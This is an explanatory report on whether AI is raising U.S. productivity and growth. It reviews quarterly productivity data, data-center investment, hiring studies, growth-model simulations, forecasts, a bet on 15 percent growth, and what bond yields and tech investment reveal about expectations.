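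Quarterly growth rates swing widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts growth of 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and only 0.2 percent in the fourth. Revisions can also be large, since the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4 percent. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites forecasts that growth would slow to 2.9 percent in the following quarter.

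### Productivity

Labor productivity is output per hour of work. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in US business outside farming, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the year to that quarter, it grew by 2.4 percent. Since the end of 2019, it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, which is faster than the 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

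The quarterly figures have supported opposite conclusions within a few months. In March 2026, after a large upward revision, Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the national data were starting to show gains from AI. But Quartz (2026) then reported first-quarter growth of only 0.3 percent. In July, the economist Ilian Mihov told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that TFP was falling in 2026. The third quarter was the strongest in six years.

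Small improvements take a long time to detect in data this noisy. If productivity growth varied randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, economists would need about 4 years of data to be fairly confident that the average had risen by 1 point, and about 16 years to be as confident of a half-point rise. A jump from 2 to 10 percent would be obvious within a year. The statistics can therefore rule out transformative growth today, but they can't show whether AI is adding half a point or nothing.

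TFP is a better guide to technology than labor productivity, which also rises when firms give workers more equipment or employ more educated people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports these growth rates for private business outside farming:

| Period | Labor productivity, % a year | TFP, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
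| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

In 2025, more capital per hour of work added 0.9 percentage points to labor productivity growth, about as much as total factor productivity (TFP) did. TFP growth fell by almost half that year, even though AI was improving and spreading quickly. The definition of transformative AI proposed by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal requires TFP growth of at least 3.6 percent a year.

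*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI, though they completed most of the analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. They expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

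Some of the pickup may not come from technology. When demand is strong, firms run their machines harder and get more out of their existing staff, which temporarily raises output per hour. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure that removes this effect. By that measure, productivity rose only 0.2 percent in the year to the end of 2025, according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026).

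Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, told Yicai that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to productivity growth since 2019. Output per hour rose by about 17 percent over that period, so AI would account for a small part of the increase. Furman's figure is a judgment, but it is close to the 0.3 percent gain implied by Korinek and colleagues' estimate of how much work AI does.

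#### Where productivity is growing fastest

The information sector includes publishing, telecommunications and data processing. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2 percent for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But the sector's productivity was already growing quickly before generative AI, and its growth has averaged 7.7 percent a year since 2010. AI could explain at most the extra 6 percentage points, unless growth would otherwise have slowed. If the sector produces about 6 percent of GDP, those 6 points add less than 0.4 points to productivity growth in the whole economy.

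In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sort industries into three groups by how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so there is no clear sign that AI has widened the gap.

The best evidence for a larger effect comes from nonfinancial corporations, where productivity rose by 5.0 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, twice as fast as in business overall. These corporations produce more than half of business output, so for both figures to be right, productivity in the rest of the sector must have fallen. That seems unlikely, and differences in the source data may explain part of the gap. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 percent over the same year.

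### Growth from building data centers

Much of the recent growth linked to AI comes from building the machines rather than from using them to do people's work. Brown attributes part of the upward revision in third-quarter GDP to stronger business investment, driven by data centers and software.

Data center construction can keep adding to GDP growth only if spending on it keeps rising. Suppose that in a $30 trillion economy, annual spending on data centers rises from $300 billion to $600 billion, and half of the extra spending goes to imported chips and servers. GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract the imports, and GDP rises by $150 billion, or 0.5 percent. If spending stays at $600 billion the next year, it adds nothing more to growth, and if it drops back to $300 billion, GDP falls by the same $150 billion.

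AI that takes over work can raise output even if construction stops rising. If it lets the same workforce produce 0.5 percent more every year, the gains accumulate. The servers built during a boom make this possible, but the size of the gains depends on how firms use them.

Soto and colleagues estimate that investment in software, data centers, power facilities and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to GDP growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026, after allowing for imports. The contribution varied widely because computer imports offset much of the investment in some quarters. The estimate also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as ordinary office computers.

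The two kinds of growth should affect prices and jobs differently. Building data centers increases demand for electricians, electricity and chips, which pushes up wages and prices. AI that replaces labor should make the services it performs cheaper and reduce demand for the people who used to perform them. Furman thinks AI has mainly added to demand so far, though its effect on supply may be growing. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have climbed for data-center inputs such as memory chips. Software prices have also risen, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. Together, these increases have raised overall inflation.

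The shortage of memory chips is a bottleneck, but it differs from the kind the complementarity claim describes because more factories would relieve it even if people kept every task they do now. Soto and colleagues report that Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's main type of computer memory. If AI spreads slowly because computing capacity is scarce, slow growth is weaker evidence that tasks only people can do are limiting the economy.

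Models of explosive growth would nevertheless predict a construction boom at an early stage. But investment figures alone can't show whether the new machines will produce enough to pay for more of them.

Countries that use AI widely but build fewer data centers would provide a cleaner test. Central banks and a university surveyed nearly 6,000 senior managers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. According to the American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 69 percent of businesses used AI. If AI use were already transforming production, growth should have surged in all four countries, not only in the United States, which has the largest construction boom. France and Canada, which have also built far less than the United States, offer some evidence on employment.

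### Jobs and hiring

Employment could respond to AI before productivity does, because a firm can stop hiring as soon as it expects to need fewer people. Most studies compare occupations where AI could do many of the tasks with those where it could do few.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used this approach in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), with monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They also compared workers within the same firm, so that a bad year for a whole company would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), they estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

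The 19 percent figure is relative. It could reflect, for example, a 10 percent drop in employment in the most exposed jobs and an 11 percent rise in the comparison group. Some of the young people who were not hired as programmers may also have found other work. The result is good evidence that something has reduced demand for beginners in these occupations. But comparing workers within a firm does not rule out causes that affect a whole occupation, such as technology companies' overhiring of programmers during the pandemic. Mihov thinks this overhiring is the real reason for many layoffs that companies attribute to AI.

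The Banque de France compared hiring across occupations before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. *Generative AI* (October 2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, with no discernible fall in total headcount. These findings are compatible because headcount responds slowly to changes in hiring. If a firm normally replaces a fifth of its staff each year and hires 10 percent fewer people than usual, its headcount falls by only 2 percent in the first year.

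Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Hiring of young Canadians fell in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in more exposed jobs. A weak economy could reduce hiring in both, and researchers who looked only at the more exposed jobs would wrongly attribute the whole decline to AI.

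Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the American labor market as small and somewhat mixed, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. These findings suggest that AI has begun to replace some junior work, but not that people are running out of tasks. High employment doesn't prove that human tasks are limiting growth, because in Restrepo's model people can keep jobs that don't limit it.

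### What these data can't show

Earlier technologies took years to affect productivity. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, notes that American productivity growth picked up only after another decade of investment. Frey reports that output per hour then grew by roughly 3 percent a year until the early 2000s.

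Part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure investment. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns 5 of them to redesign its work around AI. The firm sells about 5 percent less, so its measured productivity falls, even though the redesign may be very valuable later. National accounts mostly don't count such reorganization as investment. Measured productivity therefore dips first and rises later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

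Furman thinks some firms are in the dip now: they have hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far. He thinks most firms have not seriously adopted AI, and perhaps 10 percent have achieved large gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at American firms, found that measured gains lagged behind the gains executives perceived. This gap could reflect an early stage of the J-curve, or the executives could be too optimistic.

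GDP also leaves out most unpaid and household work. If someone uses a free chatbot to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP falls by $200, although the return still gets done. Services that firms sell can be hard to measure too. If a law firm charges by the hour and AI halves the time needed to review a contract, the firm's revenue from each review also halves. Unless statisticians notice that the price of a review has halved, they will record a drop in output instead of a gain in productivity.

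These errors could easily hide a modest benefit from AI, but they are unlikely to hide transformative growth. Business output grew by 2.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the $30 trillion economy had actually grown by 10 percent, statisticians would have missed about $2.2 trillion of output in a single year. That is about $8,000 for every American adult, which is probably more than free chatbots are worth to their users so far, and the missing amount would have to keep increasing to sustain that growth.

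Predicting what will happen next from current data is much harder. Korinek and colleagues point out that the muted effects on the labor market so far are consistent with two possibilities: AI's effects will stay modest, or the economy is at the very beginning of an extreme change. In their scenarios, modest and extreme change diverge almost entirely after 2027, so statistics from 2026 would look much the same in either case.

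### Signs that the regime is ending

Four indicators should eventually change if human tasks stop limiting growth. The table compares the expected change in each with the latest American evidence.

| Indicator | While human tasks limit growth | If the regime is ending | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Fairly steady, or changing slowly | Falls by several points a year while output grows fast | 52.7%, the lowest since 1947 |
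| Income share of AI capital | Stops rising once AI stops spreading to new tasks | Keeps growing until it is a large part of national income | No official series |
| Productivity outside computing | Grows at about its usual rate | Accelerates in most industries, including physical work | Manufacturing down 0.1% over the year |
| Wages in the remaining human tasks | Rise faster than other wages as AI makes other work plentiful | Stall while output keeps growing | No official series by task; average real hourly pay up 0.7% |

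Of the four, only the labor share is striking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.7 percent of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is not comparable with the 58 percent implied by Jones and Tonetti's data for 2023, partly because their data exclude most sales and excise taxes from income. The size of the recent change is more informative. Over the past year, output per hour rose 2.4 percent and real hourly pay rose 0.7 percent. If business prices rose as fast as consumer prices, the labor share fell by about 0.9 percentage points.

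In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030, or nearly 4 points a year. The recent decline is much slower, and higher profit margins could explain much of it. Nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose 18.7 percent over the year. AI doing work more cheaply could cause such an increase, but so could firms raising prices faster than wages.

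The wage indicator needs the most careful interpretation, because wages for tasks that only people can do could surge and then stall. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, while people still do the physical work. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. A large rise in electricians' wages would be evidence that human tasks still limited growth, even if the economy were growing very fast. If machines then learned to do electrical work, and electricians' pay stopped rising while output continued to grow, human tasks would be ceasing to limit growth.

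Data-center construction complicates this test as well, because it raises electricians' pay whether or not AI is replacing anyone. The wages of nurses or kindergarten teachers would be a better guide, since the construction boom affects demand for their work much less.

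## Projections, wagers and market prices

Projections of AI's effect on growth vary widely. A Princeton (2026) summary of research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues cites two extremes. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add a total of 0.5 percent to output over a decade, while Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, projects growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Most of this gap comes from different expectations about how much work AI will take over and how soon, and less of it from the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution across tasks.

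### Simulations based on past automation

Jones and Tonetti use their accounting of past automation to simulate the future, including the feedback loop between output, research and automation. Their two main simulations set σ at 0.3 but differ in how much faster machines improve than people. The slow one uses the gap of 3.6 percentage points a year for private business since 1950. The fast one assumes that every machine in the economy improves as computers have, so it uses the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points.

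In the slow simulation, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at constant growth. In the fast simulation, growth is 6.1 percent in 2030 and 9.6 percent in 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. If people must always do 3 percent of the tasks, growth instead eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve.

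The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, so it implies growth of about 5 percent by 2026. American business output grew by only 2.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the economy has not been on this path. If machines began to improve as quickly as in the simulation only now, the explosion would come roughly six years later than simulated.

Whether growth ever explodes depends on the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If output rises by 1 percent, the ideas it pays for eventually raise output by a further Φ percent. They give an approximate formula:

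$$\Phi \approx \frac{0.5 + \dfrac{x}{1-\sigma}}{3}$$

Here 0.5 is the rate at which people improve, $x$ is the initial percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below 1. With σ at 0.3, Φ is about 1 if $x$ is 1.7, as in private business, and about 2 if $x$ is 4, as in the computer industry.

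In the slow simulation Φ is 0.95, which implies that growth would reach 19 percent a year, though only in the very distant future. That long-run rate is sensitive to Φ, and would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.9 and 4 percent if Φ were 0.8.

Growth over the next few decades is less sensitive to σ. Raising σ to 0.5 with the other inputs unchanged would put Φ at 1.3, so growth would eventually explode. But by Jones and Tonetti's rough timing formula, the explosion would be more than 150 years away, and growth would still be only about 3 percent after fifty years. Raising $x$, the speed of automation, would affect growth this century far more.

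### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues look only as far as 2030. They set σ at 0.5 and assume that AI affects cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of workers, but not physical work. They offer their three scenarios as illustrations and assign them no probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
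| How often people or firms use AI for that work | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work that involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with an economy without AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

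Even the substantial scenario would be unusual, since the fastest annual growth of the dot-com boom was 4.7 percent, in 1999.

In the extreme scenario, growth is well above 10 percent even though tasks are complements and people still do all the physical work. Growth is this high because AI's share of work rises from 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030, leaving output about a third higher than it would have been. That gain would add about 1 percentage point a year to growth if it were spread over thirty years, but in this scenario it takes three and a half years, and almost half of it comes in the last twelve months because adoption accelerates.

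Higher TFP accounts for about 13 percentage points of the gain. Most of the rest comes from investment, because the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Unemployment reduces the gain by a few percentage points.

Complementarity slows growth only a little at this stage. Under Korinek and colleagues' formula, the extreme scenario's inputs would raise TFP by about 16 percent if σ were 1, compared with 13.4 percent at 0.5 and 12.6 percent at 0.3. A low σ matters most when some tasks are far more plentiful than others. In this scenario, AI slightly more than doubles productivity on less than a third of the work, so the remaining tasks are not yet very scarce.

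Work that only people can do would become scarce if AI went much further. Suppose AI did all cognitive work infinitely well and every displaced worker moved to the remaining human tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, output could then only about double unless the economy also added ordinary capital. At 15 percent growth a year, output doubles in less than five years, so growth that fast could not last long without capable robots or an enormous amount of other investment.

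We can compare these scenarios with Jones and Tonetti's simulations by the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. In the extreme scenario, that share averages about 9 percent, roughly five times the average pace since 1950 and twice the pace in the computer industry. In the substantial scenario, it is about 2.4 percent. The comparison is approximate because Korinek and colleagues count only automation by AI and weight tasks by pay.

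Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives another example of fast growth with complementary tasks. In the group's GATE model, σ is about 0.6, yet the default settings produce 23 percent growth in 2027. Epoch AI considers that extremely unlikely, but it finds that much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in the model. A forecaster who expects slow growth therefore needs a reason besides a σ below 1, such as slow automation.

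#### Investment and research

The results of the extreme scenario depend on how readily the economy can add capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what its owners can charge for its use. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP would be 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent. The average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI, instead of 10 percent higher, because AI would use scarce machines and buildings that workers also need.

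Research contributes almost nothing by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would otherwise have been, because a bigger research budget takes decades to have its full effect. Research in the model also raises productivity without automating anything, which is an important omission, so Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate as a likely lower bound. Davidson and colleagues include the feedback from research to automation and set σ at 1, and in one of their simulations output becomes infinite within six years.

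### One formula and a tenfold difference

Two of the best-known forecasts, both from 2024, use the same formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists Acemoglu's inputs alongside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Multiplying the first four rows gives the last.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
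| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor share in those tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Each disagreement is at most threefold, but they all go in the same direction, so they multiply to a factor of ten. The share of exposed tasks matters most.

Acemoglu (2024) defends a low estimate by arguing that most of AI's effects within a decade must come from existing technologies and improvements to them. He thinks it is basically impossible to predict with confidence what AI will do in 20 or 30 years. The argument was reasonable in 2024, but METR's tests show very large improvements since then. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI already affects 14 percent of all work, so Acemoglu's figure of 20 percent now looks low for a full decade, though the two measures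 differ.

Aghion and Bunel's forecast is also far from transformative, at about 0.7 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Even if every task were exposed and profitable to automate, a cost saving of 40 percent would raise TFP by about 23 percent over ten years, or roughly 2 points a year. For this formula to yield transformative growth, AI would have to cut costs much more or spread much faster. The formula covers only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out gains from anything AI might discover.

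Annual averages can hide a sharp acceleration in growth. The MIT Stone Center expresses the TFP gain in the extreme scenario as an average of 2.1 percentage points a year over six years. But in the last of those years, TFP grows by 7.3 percent, compared with 1 percent without AI.

### The case against double-digit growth soon

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They acknowledge that a standard textbook growth model, with innocuous-looking numbers, can produce a growth explosion once machines replace labor.

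They recommend thinking first about how rich people will be in 15 years and only then working out the growth rate. To be twice as rich in 15 years, an economy needs to grow just 4.7 percent a year. At 16.6 percent, it would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. This approach is a useful check on careless forecasts of fast growth. But a hundredfold increase is only slightly less credible for sounding absurd, because any unprecedented change would sound absurd in advance.

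According to Moll and Imas, predictions of double-digit growth rely on five assumptions, all of which have to hold:

1. Automation is fast and extends across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

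The second assumption is a version of Baumol's argument. Suppose output in automated industries grows by 30 percent a year. Those industries add 15 percentage points to GDP growth while they receive half of all spending, but only 3 points if their products become so cheap that their share falls to a tenth. Moll and Imas mention several things the rest of the spending could go to, including scarce physical inputs, messy jobs and services that people value for the human relationship.

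Cyber incidents would have to be very large or frequent to rule out fast growth by themselves. An attack that stopped all production for a week would reduce that year's output by about 2 percent, and the economy could recover from it. Repeated attacks could do more damage by making firms unwilling to rely on AI.

#### Weak consumer demand

The third assumption concerns demand rather than a shortage of human work. Firms will not raise output if they expect no one to buy the extra goods and services. In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher than without AI, but total labor income is almost unchanged, so nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. Suppose output could rise from 100 to 132, but the owners wanted to spend or invest only 24 of the extra 32. Sales would reach only 124, and firms would leave some of their new capacity idle.

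Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that job losses could reduce demand in ways their model doesn't include. Their output figures are what the economy could produce if there were enough buyers.

But demand need not stay weak. The owners could spend the money on data centers and robots, which would raise demand now and output later. Central banks could cut interest rates, and governments could transfer some of the gains to workers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at what it would have been without AI and leave the rest of the economy more than 20 percent better off. Weak demand could delay fast growth, but governments and central banks have ways to raise it even if no more tasks are automated.

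#### Whether all five assumptions are necessary

The extreme scenario shows that not all five conditions have to hold. In it, growth exceeds 15 percent even though machines take over no physical work and research adds almost nothing. Fast automation of office work could be enough for a few years of double-digit growth if demand and investment keep up. Growth above 10 percent for decades would require far more of the conditions to hold.

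A list of necessary assumptions can also make a conclusion seem less likely than it is, if readers treat the assumptions as independent. If each of the five had an independent 60 percent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 8 percent. But they are not independent, because AI that could automate most of the economy could probably automate research too, and the prospect of very high returns would encourage investment.

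### Critics who expect faster automation

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks Jones and Tonetti's model is a sound account of past automation but contains little specific to AI. He suggests five changes.

The first is to let researchers choose their targets. In the model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks, but in practice companies would have strong incentives to work on whatever was holding back output. If nursing became the bottleneck, investors would put more money into nursing robots. This would speed up automation where it mattered most, but only if those tasks could technically be automated.

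The second is to treat AI research separately from other research, so that better AI could speed up its own development. In the model, all ideas belong to a single stock, and faster progress in AI has to work through the output of the whole economy.

Coey also doubts that parameters estimated from past data will stay the same. For example, AI might make it easier to find and combine earlier ideas. Jones and Tonetti assume that, with technology's other effects held constant, 10 percent more research spending eventually produces about 3.3 percent more ideas. If AI raised that 3.3 percent to 5 percent, Φ in the slow simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. By the same rough timing formula, that would still take more than a century. Changes to the research process therefore greatly alter long-run growth, but they bring fast growth within decades only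 if automation also speeds up.

His fourth suggestion is to add digital workers whose numbers can grow through investment. This would change less than it seems to, because in Jones and Tonetti's model capital can already replace people completely within a task. Digital workers would make a difference only if they could do tasks that existing machines can't.

The last extension is to let machines make people better at the tasks they keep, as when a nurse uses software that spots early signs of infection. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year at their own tasks, and this rate eventually limits growth if some tasks are never automated. If AI raised it to 3 percent, the permanent bottleneck would remain but would allow faster growth than today's. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building models that include them.

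#### The date of capable robots

Bayesian Investor's simpler objection is that machines will soon do the tasks Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep. The post predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of those tasks economic growth requires, and that general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around the same time. After that, energy and other physical constraints would limit growth more than labor.

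Bayesian Investor estimates that this difference over robots explains nearly all the disagreement with Jones about growth. The post also points out that the data on past automation end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

The argument assumes that the rapid progress in METR's tests, which are mostly software tasks, will extend to physical work. Bayesian Investor argues that robot software can now learn well enough that it mainly needs more computing power and data, and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. That may be right, but robots also have to be cheap, durable and available in large numbers before they can replace many workers. Even if a suitable robot existed in 2030, factories would need time to build hundreds of millions of them. The forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 allows ten years for that, so it is more plausible than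 the forecast that robots will be ready by 2030.

### What the public and executives expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do eight kinds of cognitive work as well as a skilled professional, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or assist them, and how long displaced workers would need to find a new occupation. They then put the answers into their model instead of asking about economic growth, which most people would find hard to estimate.

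The typical respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight kinds of work by 2030. People would use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and it would reduce the time needed by about a third. In the model, the median respondent's answers imply growth of 5.3 percent a year by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The implied rates for the middle half of respondents range from 3 to 10 percent, so about a quarter are at 10 percent or more.

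These respondents may not expect such growth. The calculation includes only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, and it uses Korinek and colleagues' values for everything the survey did not cover. The answers also vary widely. About 30 percent of respondents expect AI to save no time on work that suits it, while 49 percent expect it to cut the time at least in half. Thirty-nine percent think AI will be able to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, and 40 percent think it never will.

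Executives expect less. In a survey that Bloom and colleagues ran with central banks, about 6,000 executives reported that AI had little effect on productivity over the previous three years but expected it to double productivity growth over the next three, according to Princeton. If output per hour would otherwise grow by 2 percent, that means 4 percent, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline and far from transformative. Executives know their own firms well but may know little about how quickly AI will improve.

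Forecasts from financial and consulting firms are near the middle of this range or lower. Acemoglu cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that generative AI would raise world GDP by 7 percent over a decade. Korinek and colleagues match their substantial scenario to similar forecasts from 2023, though the scenario reaches a gain of about that size by 2030. People at AI companies tend to expect much more. Moll and Imas quote an Anthropic researcher who advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

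### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, Moll and a partner bet against the philosopher William MacAskill and two others that growth would stay below 15 percent a year. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. MacAskill's side staked $60,000, and Moll's side staked $240,000.

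At those odds, a bettor who cared only about the expected number of dollars would take MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth were above 20 percent, and Moll's side if it were below. But a dollar may be worth less to people in a world that has become much richer. If it were worth half as much, the break-even chance would be one in three. MacAskill's side would then have to think fast growth more likely than the odds suggest, while Moll's side could accept the bet even if it put the chance somewhat above 20 percent. (If MacAskill wins, his $40,000 goes to charity, and the value of a dollar there could fall by less.)

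The bet does not test whether human tasks limit growth. Moll's side would win even if the economy grew by 10 percent a year until 2033, which would be transformative. In the extreme scenario, people would still do all the physical work, yet MacAskill's side would win in 2030. The odds do show that some economists and AI experts disagree enough about the next seven years to risk substantial sums.

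### What market prices can reveal

Far more money depends on the prices of bonds and shares, so economists have looked there for signs that investors expect a takeoff. The clearest prediction concerns real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many people think this way, interest rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to save. In a standard model,

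$$r = \delta + \gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, δ measures impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent raises the real interest rate by 8 percentage points.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* (first published in 2023). They pointed out that expecting AI to cause human extinction should also raise interest rates, because people would see little point in saving. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades.

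In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had made investors expect faster growth. In a standard model, the fall means that investors either lowered their expectations of consumption growth or came to see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or extraordinary abundance, as less likely.

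Low yields are good evidence against a widespread, confident belief in lasting transformative growth, but weak evidence against a modest chance of it. A 30-year yield is roughly an average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the period. If they were certain that growth would be 10 percent for the last 20 of those years, the yield would rise by more than 5 percentage points. If they saw a one-in-five chance of 10 percent growth lasting just 5 years, it would rise by less than 0.3 points. Changes in inflation, government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide an effect that small.

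Interest rates also depend on who expects to gain. In the extreme scenario, the owners of capital become much richer, but cognitive workers lose jobs and income. Workers who expect this might save more as a precaution, which would push rates down even as economic growth accelerated. Yields could therefore fall after an AI release even as people raise their forecasts of total output, as long as many savers expect to receive little of it.

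If a takeoff did raise interest rates, the higher rates would also make it harder to finance. In the extreme scenario, the annual return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues note that their model does not link this return to economic growth and that adding the link could raise the return substantially. A project that pays 9 percent a year would attract money if savers demanded 8.3 percent, but not if they demanded 15 percent.

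#### Investment by technology companies

Investment by the companies that build AI suggests much more optimism. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts suggested this would roughly double in 2026. The paper argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless they expect profits to grow in proportion. In its model, spending on this scale can be explained only by a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive.

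That is a large change for the sector but not necessarily for the economy. If the AI sector accounted for 2 percent of GDP, a 2.7-fold rise in its productivity would directly raise total output by about 2 percent. The effect could be much larger if AI spread to other industries, but a company can also make a good profit on a data center by winning business from competitors. To explore what might follow, Wachter and Wachter consider a two-year period in which another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of starting each year. They chose that probability as an input, so it is not a market forecast.

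High share prices are just as ambiguous, because investors may expect a few companies to earn larger profits without expecting the whole economy to grow faster. Rising share prices would be better evidence that investors expect a takeoff if long-term real interest rates and the share prices of companies outside the AI industry rose too. Even then, investors could be wrong about how soon machines will do the remaining human tasks.
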